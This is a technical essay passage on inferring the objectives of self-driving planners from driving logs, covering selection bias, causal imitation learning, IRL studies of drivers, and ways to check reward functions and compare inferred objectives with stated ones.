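The planner's beliefs and instructions distort the choices in a log. Those choices may also be unrepresentative, partly because the planner's caution determines which situations it gets into. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead. A car travelling at 12 metres per second has to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop before reaching them, while one that has already slowed to 8 metres per second needs only 2.1 m/s². If a planner always slows down near pedestrians, its log will contain gentle stops and no emergencies. An analyst can't tell from this log how hard the planner would brake if a pedestrian stepped out closer to the car, or what risk it would accept to avoid a harsh stop.

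Drivers also influence which situations appear in the logs, because they decide where to use the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data on FSD, acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. Tesla raises this as a problem for comparing collision rates, but it also affects inferred objectives, because drivers who switch the system off before a difficult junction keep the planner's most informative choices out of the logs.

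The kinds of selection described so far only leave gaps in the data. The maximum-entropy model estimates the probability of each choice given the scene, so if scenes enter the log for reasons the analyst has recorded, the weights remain uncertain but are not systematically wrong. Selection that depends on the choice itself is worse because it can bias the weights. In the original cyclist example, the planner chose A (passing at once) 21 times, B 58 times and C 21 times, which gave equal weights to delay and closeness. Now suppose that a nervous driver takes over in 14 of the 21 cases of A, and the analyst discards every trip with an intervention. The remaining counts are 7, 58 and 21, and the inferred weights become 1.38 for delay and 1.75 for closeness. A unit of closeness now seems to count as much as 1.26 seconds of delay, which makes the planner look more careful than it is.

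Drivers often intervened in the real tests. The Belgian driver cut short some attempts to overtake cyclists, and in the University of Queensland's account, dropping every intervention would remove more than 90% of the school-zone encounters. Keeping these trips and treating the driver's braking as the planner's would also make the planner look careful. The analyst cannot count each intervention as a violation either, because a cautious driver may have taken over just before the car would have slowed down by itself.

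The most useful log fields here are the exact time the human took over and the planner's plan at that moment. The plan shows what the car was about to do for the next few seconds, so the analyst can include it as the planner's choice. Engineers can also rerun the scene in simulation without the intervention, though simulated road users may not react as real ones would.

Lists of violations have the reverse problem. Austin's 19 cases include only buses that Waymo cars passed illegally, so they are good evidence that a fault exists but don't show how often the cars stop correctly. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March also needs careful interpretation. A citation requires someone or something to record the violation, as the cameras on the bus did in January, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. A log of every encounter with a stopped bus, including the uneventful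 ones, would provide the total needed to calculate a violation rate.

### Imitating a driver who sees more

Researchers in causal imitation learning study what can be learned from an expert who has information the learner lacks. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of human drivers filmed from above by drones. The drone data contain the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate.

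In their simplified version, the traffic situation $Z$, the tail light $L$ and the action $X$ each take two values. For each combination of situation and tail light, one action earns a reward $Y$ of 1 and the other earns 0. The driver always picks the right action and so averages 1. But the tail light is on half the time in either traffic situation, so in the drone data the driver accelerates half the time in both. A learner that copies these frequencies exactly will accelerate as often as the driver, but often at the wrong moment, and will average only 0.5. An analyst who fitted a cost to the same data by maximum-entropy IRL would find equal costs for both actions and conclude that the driver was indifferent, even though the driver has very strong preferences.

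Zhang and colleagues give a test for when imitation is possible despite missing information. The test uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

1. Draw the arrows between the scene, the hidden variables, the action and the reward.
2. Remove every arrow that leaves the action.
3. Look for a set of variables available to the learner that blocks all the remaining connections between the action and the reward.

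If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's reward by copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of those variables. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, though the numbers in the data sometimes can. In the drone example, the tail light influences both the action and the reward, and no recorded variable blocks this connection. If the tail light influenced the action but not the reward, recording the traffic situation would be enough.

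The speed limits in Brussels resemble this easier case. If the Tesla's wrong limits depended only on the street and on chance, an imitator could copy the car's speeds street by street. It would then do exactly as well as the Tesla on any measure based on the true limit, including how often it broke that limit. Its success would not show whether the original planner had the wrong limit or gave the right one too little weight.

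Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without recorded rewards, no amount of data can determine how much reward a policy earns, but a learner can sometimes still guarantee that it earns the same as the expert. Matching the expert's behaviour therefore requires less than recovering its objective.

A planner makes many decisions in a row, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to sequences. Its example is a human driver who reacts to car horns that a camera-based learner cannot hear. If the cameras cover the cars behind and to the side, the learner can work out from those cars' positions when a horn would sound, and imitate the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. The learner also has to check each decision on the assumption that it will make all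 the later ones itself. A later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier error, so the whole sequence can be imitable even when one decision in it isn't.

These tests require a causal diagram, and they treat all hidden variables alike. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knew but the data omit from disturbances that nobody observed. They write the recorded action as

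$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ the recorded state, $u_t$ the expert's extra knowledge and $\varepsilon_t$ the disturbance. A gust of wind, for example, may push a car sideways for two seconds and alter its recorded steering at the same time. A learner that simply copied the data would treat the altered steering as the driver's response to the car's position.

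Their algorithm, DML-IL, uses older parts of the trajectory to avoid this. If no disturbance lasts longer than $k$ steps, the history $h_{t-k}$ up to $k$ steps ago cannot be correlated with the present one. The algorithm therefore looks for a policy $\pi_h$, based on the whole history, whose errors average zero given that older history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

When disturbances last longer, the algorithm has to use older history, which is less informative about the present. DML-IL outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated tasks, including robot control. The policy it learns averages over everything the expert might have known, given the history, and Shao and colleagues point out that the hidden knowledge itself still cannot be identified. For a driving planner, that knowledge would include the speed limit it was using.

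Older causal methods also perform poorly on long tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested two of them on simulated robots that had to cross a maze. The learner could not see which way the robot was facing and had only a compass that a hidden wind also disturbed. The table gives success rates as a percentage of the expert's.

| Task | Direct copying with causal adjustment | Adversarial learning with causal adjustment |
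|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, medium maze | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 71.2 | 13.1 |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 30.8 | 0 |

In direct copying, small errors accumulate until the robot reaches places the expert never visited. The adversarial method has to complete a route by chance before it can learn the later parts. Two new algorithms, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. They apply the causal test to a short sliding window of recent steps, because applying it to the whole history would take too much computation. Methods without causal adjustment almost always failed because they relied on the compass, which was related to the expert's turns in the training data only through that particular wind. The causal test rules out the compass, so recording more variables doesn't help unless the analyst knows which ones to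 use.

None of these experiments involved road driving, and one of the new algorithms, Causal SQIL, shows that a good imitation can reveal little about objectives. It gives a reward of 1 for every step the expert took and 0 for every step of its own, then learns to maximise the total. This is close to one of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which the agent's only goal is to do what it does. A driving policy trained this way might reproduce a planner's behaviour very well, but its reward would not show how the planner weighs delay against closeness.

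The causal diagram is still useful to an analyst who wants the weights, because it shows which fields the log must contain. If the log holds everything that entered the planner's choice, including its belief and its instructions, no hidden variable connects the scene to the action, and the analyst can fit $P(\tau\mid b,m)$ directly. The analyst can then measure perception errors separately by comparing the logged beliefs with the true scene. For the car in Brussels, the analyst would get one figure for how often the software had the wrong limit and another for how much delay the planner would accept to stay within a correct one.

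## What experiments on driving data have recovered

With a log that includes the planner's candidates, beliefs and instructions, an analyst should in principle be able to infer its weights. The direct test is to infer the weights of a driver from its driving when the true weights are known, then compare the inferred weights with the true ones. Only one of the five studies below does this. The others measure something easier, such as how well the inferred weights predict a path. All five date from 2020 to 2023, so they do not cover the learned scorers that came later.

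### Simulated drivers with known weights

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, simulated two cars on a two-lane road, one of which had to merge into the other's lane. Each driver maximised a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. The researchers tuned the weights by hand until the drivers behaved reasonably, then generated 30 merges from random starting positions.

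In a merge, the best action depends on what the other driver will do. The simulated drivers differ in how far ahead they reason about this:

- A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object and maximises its immediate reward.
- A level-1 driver expects the other to behave like a level-0 driver, and plans accordingly.
- A level-2 driver expects a level-1 driver, and so on.

The choices are also partly random. A driver of level $k$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q_k(s,a)}$, where $Q_k$ is the total reward it expects from that action and $\lambda$ sets how consistently it picks the best one. The IRL method is not given the drivers' levels. It starts by treating all levels as equally likely, updates their probabilities after each recorded action, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

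The inferred weights made the recorded merges almost as probable as the true weights did. They also had a high linear correlation with the true weights and ranked the features in much the same order. Tian and colleagues compared their method with two others that make different assumptions about how drivers reason. They call this comparison a sanity check because the simulated drivers follow the model that their own method assumes.

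Correlation is a weak measure of whether a method has recovered trade-offs. Suppose the true weights on comfort, safety and progress are 1, 2 and 3, and a method returns 11, 12 and 13. The correlation is perfect and the order is right, but the true weight on progress is three times the weight on comfort, while the inferred weights are almost equal. An analyst would need to know the error in each ratio between weights.

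### One set of merges, three accounts of the drivers

The same researchers then applied all three methods to human drivers in INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. They used 30 merges for fitting and 15 for testing, and repeated each fit 15 times from random starting weights.

| Assumption about the drivers | Merging driver emphasises | Other driver emphasises | Average distance from the real paths | Correct predictions of who yields |
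|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels differ, and the method infers them | All three about equally | Progress and comfort | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone is level 1 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each driver knows the other's path in advance | Safety and comfort | Safety in some fits, progress in others | 24.02 | 60% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the rival assumptions bias the inferred weights. Their own method predicted the merges much better, and they find its result intuitive, since drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the others. But nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so the experiment can't confirm any of the three accounts. It does show that, in the same 30 recordings, the driver with right of way can look either careful or hurried depending on the assumption.

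An analyst could make the same mistake with a planner. A planner may merge because it predicts that the other car will make room. If the log doesn't contain that prediction and the analyst assumes the other car will hold its speed, the analyst will infer too low a weight on closeness.

### Drivers who are more erratic in some places

The standard maximum-entropy model applies one level of randomness to all of a driver's choices. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it vary with the situation:

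$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\mu(s)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\mu(s)}}$$

The larger $\mu(s)$ is, the more random the choice in state $s$. Along with the reward, the method learns $\mu$ from features of the situation. For a planner, a larger $\mu$ in rain could represent less reliable perception.

One test uses a simulated three-lane highway with a known reward. The driver should go as fast as possible, but should not exceed twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features measure the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead. The reward is highly nonlinear in these features, so a weighted sum of them cannot express it well. The researchers gave each method 4 to 128 demonstrations of 32 steps and repeated every test with eight random environments.

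Each method's score was how much of the true reward a driver would lose by following the learned policy. In the environments the demonstrations came from, the weighted methods lost less reward than the standard ones, especially when there were few demonstrations. In new environments, the weighted methods had a modest advantage when the features were discrete and none when they were continuous.

This score does not compare the inferred reward with the true one, so a policy can lose nothing even if its reward is wrong. In the cyclist example, every ratio between 0.5 and 2 led to the same choice. The results in new environments are more informative, because a wrong reward is more likely to change behaviour there. The advantage mostly disappeared in those tests, so the flexible randomness may have helped the method fit the demonstrations without improving its estimate of the reward.

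With this formula, the ambiguity between large weights and low randomness also arises in each separate state. Varied choices in a state can mean either that the options are nearly equal in value or that the driver is erratic there. Bui and colleagues first fit the reward with the randomness fixed and then adjust both together, which gives the search a sensible starting point but does not remove the ambiguity. If a planner put less weight on closeness in rain, an analyst using this model might report only that it was more erratic in rain.

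### An automated car with a known training reward

Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, applied IRL to an automated driver. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive from camera images in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. The reward at each step was

$$R=1\cdot\Delta D+1\cdot Y-100\,(CV+CO)-0.5\,OS$$

where $\Delta D$ is the distance covered and $Y$ the forward speed. $CV$ and $CO$ equal 1 when the car hits a vehicle or an object, and $OS$ equals 1 when it is off the road. One step in collision therefore counts as much as 200 steps off the road. If the network learned to pursue this reward, an IRL method that recovers trade-offs should find roughly the same ratio.

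Their aim, however, was to find situations in which the car is likely to fail. They proceeded in four steps.

1. They recorded 50 drives on a straight road, 50 at a pedestrian crossing and 50 at a three-way junction.
2. They trained an imitator by adversarial IRL, together with a discriminator that estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the car instead of the imitator. The inferred reward of an action is $\log D-\log(1-D)$.
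3. They let the car drive each scenario 20 more times, computed the inferred reward at every step, and set a threshold for each scenario at the mean minus two standard deviations.
4. In the tests, they added slight noise whenever the inferred reward fell below the threshold. The noise affected either the camera image or the movements of pedestrians and other cars.

The threshold selects the steps with unusually low inferred rewards. If the rewards followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of steps would fall below it. Sharif and Marijan apply the same rule to skewed distributions, where up to 20% of steps can fall below it. In the tests, their method disturbed 9.8% of the steps on average.

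At the pedestrian crossing the threshold was −3.85. This corresponds to a $D$ of about 2%, meaning the discriminator assigned a probability of about 98% that an action of the car had come from the imitator. Sharif and Marijan interpret such steps as moments when the car is uncertain, but a low value means only that the action looked more typical of the imitator than of the car.

Reported failure rates rose by 35 percentage points for collisions with vehicles, 23 for collisions with objects, 48 for collisions with pedestrians and 50 for leaving the road. Each figure comes from the scenario and type of noise that produced the largest rise. The table shows the failure rates for three of these increases.

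| Failure | Scenario | Source of noise | Rate without noise | Rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | Crossing | Pedestrian's movements | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Collision with an object | Crossing | Pedestrian's movements | 0% | 23.8% |
| Leaving the road | Junction | Camera image | 18.9% | 69.8% |

The rate of leaving the road thus rose by a factor of 3.7, a much larger change than one would expect from the "50%" figure. On the straight road, the same method caused no collisions and only a few road departures.

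For comparison, the researchers added noise at random to about half of the steps, and then to every step. Both caused failures about 11% of the time on average, compared with 34% for the targeted noise. This supports the claim that low inferred rewards mark vulnerable moments. It is unclear, though, why noise at every step caused fewer failures than targeted noise at a tenth of them, since it also covers the vulnerable steps.

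None of this shows that the method recovered the car's trade-offs. Sharif and Marijan had both the inferred reward and the known one but never compared them. They could have checked whether the inferred reward falls about 200 times as far for a collision as for a step off the road.

The method might well have failed that check. The car never collided in normal driving on the straight road, so it would be hard to tell from a log of those drives whether the collision penalty was 100 or 50. Distance covered and forward speed rise and fall together, so their separate weights would also be hard to infer. A mismatch would be hard to interpret too, because the network may have learned an objective that differs from its training reward.

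The discriminator causes a further problem. If the imitator became perfect, the discriminator could only guess. $D$ would then be 0.5 everywhere, and the inferred reward would be zero for every action. The usual form of adversarial IRL, which Bui and colleagues describe, avoids this by building a reward function $f$ into the discriminator:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the imitator's probability of taking the action. Even when the imitation is good, $f$ must differ between likely and unlikely actions. Sharif and Marijan describe an ordinary classifier instead, so their inferred reward depends on both the car and how well the imitator has learned to drive.

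### Separate weights for a hundred drivers

For human drivers, there are no true weights to check the recovered ones against. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) examines whether drivers differ enough to need separate weights. It uses 100 cars selected from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories. The cars were all recorded on one stretch of US Highway 101 during a single morning, and half of them changed lanes.

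Each car was in view for about 50 to 70 seconds. The researchers cut its track into 50 segments of five seconds, using 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. For each segment, they generated about 30 alternatives by combining different target speeds with staying in the lane or changing lanes. They simulated how nearby cars would react to each one. They then used maximum-entropy IRL to infer weights on speed, acceleration, jerk, the time gaps ahead and behind, and the braking the driver would force on others.

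| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard formulas for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

For the two IRL models, the error is the distance between the driver's real position and the nearest of the three most probable trajectories. The other two models produce only one trajectory each, which explains part of the gap in error.

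The comparison between separate and shared weights is fairer in this respect, but its test segments are not independent of its training segments. Each car's 50 five-second segments add up to 250 seconds, far more than the time the car was in view, so they must overlap. On a 60-second track, each segment would start about 1.1 seconds after the one before and share almost four seconds with it. The researchers picked the training segments at random, so most test segments largely repeat driving from the training data. The separate weights may therefore do better partly because they were fitted to the same minute of traffic, and not only because they were fitted to the same driver.

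Some of the weights are also weaker evidence about the drivers than they seem. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 because this gave better predictions than learning it. They replaced each human trajectory with a smooth curve that had the same start and end conditions, since real driving was too noisy to match their generated curves. This removes much of the roughness within each five-second segment before the method infers a weight on jerk, so a driver who braked in small jabs could end up with the same curve as one who braked evenly.

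They acknowledge that the assumption of a linear reward with constant weights may not hold in reality and that their alternatives may not cover every manoeuvre. They also say the inferred reward is tailored to scoring those alternatives, and that using it as an ordinary reward for reinforcement learning needs further investigation.

### Fitted drivers that crash

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested inferred weights more strictly by having a simulated driver use them and checking whether it performed the same manoeuvre as the human. They extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They took the reward function from an earlier study. Its four features are departure from the desired speed, position in the lane, closeness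 to the road edge and closeness to other vehicles.

The researchers fitted separate weights to every lane change, but the calculation failed for 2,302 of them, or 41%. In 97% of the failures, the search was pushing strongly towards rewarding the driver for departing from the desired speed. This did not happen in any of the 100 successful cases they checked. They did not know each driver's desired speed, so they had used the highest speed in the recording. A driver who slows down to fit into a gap moves away from this assumed desired speed, as if that were the aim. The failures were probably not a random sample of drivers, so results from the remaining cases may not represent the whole group.

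Siebinga and colleagues then put each of the 3,279 fitted driver models back into the scene its weights came from and gave it the exact future paths of all nearby vehicles. Every human driver in these scenes had changed lanes safely.

| Fitted driver's behaviour | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
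| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Counting failed fits, the method reproduced the human's manoeuvre in only 24% of the lane changes. Even the fitted drivers that did change lanes left smaller margins than the humans. Their time gap to the vehicle ahead averaged 0.85 seconds when they crossed the line, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans. They were also closing in on that vehicle much faster relative to the remaining distance.

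Many of the collisions came from the closeness feature, which falls off with distance as a bell curve and does not depend on relative speed. Suppose a driver is 45 metres behind a lorry and approaching it at 15 metres per second, three seconds from a collision. The driver moves left, to a position 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at the driver's speed. With a bell curve width of 15 metres, one of the two best settings in the study, the new position counts as about 12 times as dangerous as the old one.

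The search can fit this sensible move only by giving closeness a low weight. When the simulated driver uses that weight in the same scene, it has no reason to enter the left lane, where closeness is higher, and the weight is too low to make it brake, so it runs into the lorry. An analyst who read the weight literally would conclude that a person who had just avoided a collision cared little about collisions. Siebinga and colleagues recommend using features from research on human drivers, such as time to collision.

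Another problem was that the model planned only five video frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, so it couldn't represent the benefit of overtaking a lorry further ahead. The researchers also note that each set of weights came from a single lane change, but they expect more data to help only slightly because the features cause most of the trouble.

This is a strong result about one reward function, but it does not show that IRL fails in general. Siebinga and colleagues say that models with other features need their own validation. A developer who knows the planner's features and target speed would avoid two of the causes of failure.

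### Why accurate prediction does not confirm the weights

A model with the right weights, features and candidates should predict well. The reverse does not follow, because wrong weights can also predict well.

Predictions depend on the order in which the weights rank the candidates, and many sets of weights produce the same order. In the study by Huang and colleagues, neighbouring candidates differ by 1 metre per second in target speed, so their end points are about 2.5 metres apart after five seconds. Any weights that put the same three candidates at the top produce the same error. The difference in error between separate and shared weights is about 0.6 metres, about a quarter of the spacing between neighbouring candidates.

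Errors in one part of a model can also compensate for errors in another. Huang and colleagues reran their method without letting nearby cars react to the driver. The weights fitted the training data slightly better, even though this assumption is less realistic. On the test segments, the error rose by only 8 centimetres with separate weights (from 2.07 to 2.15 metres), and by 49 centimetres with shared ones (from 2.68 to 3.17 metres).

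Bui and colleagues tested their method on 1,832 taxi trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge. Letting the randomness in drivers' choices vary across the road network raised the average match between predicted and real routes from 87.6% to 89.3%. The improvement came from modeling where drivers are erratic, so it is little evidence that the weights on travel time and other features became more accurate.

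The average distance between a predicted path and the real one can hide the errors that matter most. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path may stay close to the real one and still hit a car in the next lane. The lanes in the NGSIM recordings are 3.66 metres wide, so two 1.8-metre-wide cars driving side by side in the middle of their lanes are about 1.9 metres apart. A two-metre error towards the other car would therefore mean a collision, while the same error along the road may be harmless.

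Predictions are better evidence of a planner's objective when the analyst tests them in scenes where rival sets of weights would lead to different choices, such as scenes without the planner's usual option.

### The missing experiment

None of these five studies infers the objective of a commercial vehicle from its own logs and compares it with the design. Sharif and Marijan wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used IRL to represent the behaviour of automated vehicles for testing. They studied a network they had trained themselves.

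A developer with a written cost function could run the following experiment, which would compare the known weights directly with the inferred ones and show how much access an analyst needs.

1. Engineers make several versions of one planner that differ only in their weights. One might have 50% more weight on closeness, another half the weight on jerk. They also include two identical copies, to check whether analysts report differences that don't exist.
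2. An independent referee keeps the list of weights and gives the versions neutral labels.
3. All versions drive the same re-simulated scenes, including many in which the aims conflict. The safety filter, the perception software and the traffic stay the same.
4. Analysts first receive only the trajectories and surroundings. Later they receive the candidates and filter decisions, and finally the planner's beliefs and instructions. At each stage they report a 95% interval for every ratio of weights before they see more.
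5. The referee reveals the weights and counts how many of the intervals contain the true ratio. If the intervals are honest, about 19 in 20 should.
6. The analysts also predict each version's choices in new scenes where its usual best option is unavailable.

The number of useful scenes determines how small a change the analysts can detect. In the cyclist example, 100 choices gave an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 around a ratio of 1, which would be narrow enough to detect a weight that had doubled. Distinguishing a ratio of 1 from 1.1 would take intervals a quarter as wide, which requires about 1,600 choices for each version. If the planner is deterministic, each choice has to come from a different scene.

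The stage at which the intervals become accurate would matter as much as their accuracy. If they contain the true ratios only once analysts have the planner's candidates and beliefs, the method works for developers and for regulators with access to developers' records, but not for outsiders. If they miss the true ratios even at the last stage, the features or the assumption about how the planner chooses must be wrong.

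The same design would work for a planner that uses a network to score its candidates, as long as a formula with readable weights combines the network's outputs. Engineers could change one weight in that formula without retraining the network. To study the commercial vehicle itself, the analysts would repeat the inference on public-road logs from the software version that customers or passengers ride in. The developer could keep its weights confidential by showing them only to the referee.

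## Comparing the inferred objective with the stated one

A statement such as "our car gives cyclists plenty of room" is too vague for any inferred weights to contradict, so an analyst has to make it more precise first.

### From a statement to an exchange rate

A testable claim includes two aims that can conflict, a unit for each, a threshold, and the scenes it covers. An example is "On city streets, the car drives a metre closer to a cyclist only if this saves at least three seconds." The developer should set the threshold before anyone analyses the log, because a threshold set afterwards could be chosen to fit the results.

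The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their features. Closeness measures how far a gap falls below 1.5 metres. Suppose one unit means being a metre below that limit for one second, and passing a cyclist takes two seconds. Passing at 0.5 metres instead of 1.5 then adds two units, so

$$\text{seconds of delay per metre of clearance}=2\times\frac{w_{\text{close}}}{w_{\text{delay}}}$$

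In the log where the planner chose trajectories A, B and C 21, 58 and 21 times, the ratio was about 1 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2). The planner therefore gives up a metre of clearance to save about 2 seconds (interval 1.6 to 2.4). A claim is consistent with the log if the whole interval satisfies it, inconsistent if no part of the interval does, and undecided otherwise.

This interval accounts only for the limited number of choices, but the result also depends on the set of alternatives. If the analyst's sampler had produced ten near-copies of A, the same log would have given an interval from 2.5 to 3.2 seconds.

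| Claim: the car gives up a metre only to save at least | Verdict with A, B and C (1.6 to 2.4 s) | Verdict with ten copies of A (2.5 to 3.2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Consistent | Consistent |
| 2 seconds | Undecided | Consistent |
| 3 seconds | Inconsistent | Undecided |

Without the planner's candidate set (the options it had), an analyst can report a firm verdict on only the first of the three claims. A longer log would narrow both intervals but would not bring them together.

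### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Anyone with the reward formula can check whether it matches its designers' intent before the car has driven. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks and review 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

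| Check | Question | Result, where they give one |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly in 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | What crash rate does it accept? | All 9 accept a worse rate than that of a drunk teenager |
| Loopholes | Does it encourage bad behaviour seen after training? | One racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
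| Missing outcomes | Does it ignore something important, such as comfort? | |
| Redundant outcomes | Does it count something twice, such as damage in both a collision penalty and repair costs? | |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication omit details such as the length of a time step? | 9 of 10 |

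Shaping can backfire even when it sounds sensible. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the best policies unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, the crash scores about 501 points and staying parked scores 0. (One of the seven rewards that fail this check is for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

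The third check looks for the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have equal expected rewards. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip and $p$ the probability that it succeeds, this happens when

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two rewards that passed the second check is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and waiting therefore have the same average score when the probability of crossing safely is $p=9.1/10.9\approx0.835$, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car averages more than about 0.11 kilometres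 between crashes.

The most cautious of the nine rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds. Its threshold is 1.02 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 drive about 2,000 times as far per collision. To raise the intersection reward's threshold even to the level of these drivers, on the same assumptions, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

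Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because a car crashes often early in training and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a better policy, or raise the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. Their calculation depends on assumptions about trip lengths and treats a parked car as one that runs out of time. The threshold falls to about 0.05 kilometres with the 60-second limit that the intersection paper uses where the view is blocked, because waiting scores worse. These assumptions can shift the results, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the rewards to require driving as safely as an ordinary human.

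*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) again found collision penalties that designers had set by hand. Many of these penalties were the same for a slight bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and several of the rewards ignored comfort.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which could also help set the threshold for an exchange rate. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Suppose that passing a cyclist one metre closer raises the chance of killing them by one in 100 million, and that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The added risk then costs 11.6 cents, as much as 21 seconds of the passenger's time. By this standard, a planner that passes a metre closer to save two seconds is far too hasty. The result depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate,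 but other people can inspect and dispute that estimate more easily than a weight that engineers found by trial and error.

An analyst could run the same checks on an inferred reward. The crash-risk check would rarely work, though, because a log without crashes contains little information about the weight on collisions. It is better to run that check on the code.

### Distances between objectives

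An exchange rate compares only two features at a time. If an objective has a dozen features, or a neural network computes the reward, an analyst may want one number for the difference between the inferred objective and the encoded one. The straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is a poor choice for that number.

| Inferred weights on delay and closeness | Straight-line distance from the code | Distance based on correlation |
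|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 28.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| −0.1 and −0.3 | 3.5 | 1 |

The weights in the first row give exactly the same trade-off as those in the code, yet their straight-line distance from the code's weights is the largest. The weights in the last row reverse every preference but are much closer to the code's weights than those in the first row are.

The last column comes from a method by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first removes any potential shaping from each reward function $R$ by replacing it with

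$$R(x,u,x')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(x',U,X')-R(x,U,X')-\gamma R(X,U,X')\big]$$

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for every step that leaves state $x$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $x$ by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The second term in the formula does the same for the state where the step ends, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

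$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The table shows only this second calculation, for scenes in which delay and closeness vary independently and by equal amounts. If delay and closeness always rose in proportion in the sample, any two pairs of positive weights would have a distance of zero. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling as wide a range of plausible steps as possible. For an audit, the sample should include many scenes in which the aims conflict.

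A small EPIC distance limits how much reward one would lose by optimising the wrong function. The bound is

$$16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\,\frac{D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the reward at one step, and $K$ depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the optimal policies take. This bound can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a perfect sample ($K=1$), a distance of 0.07 allows a loss of 112 typical rewards, while a typical reward at every step forever adds up to only 100. A distance of 0.07 therefore guarantees very little.

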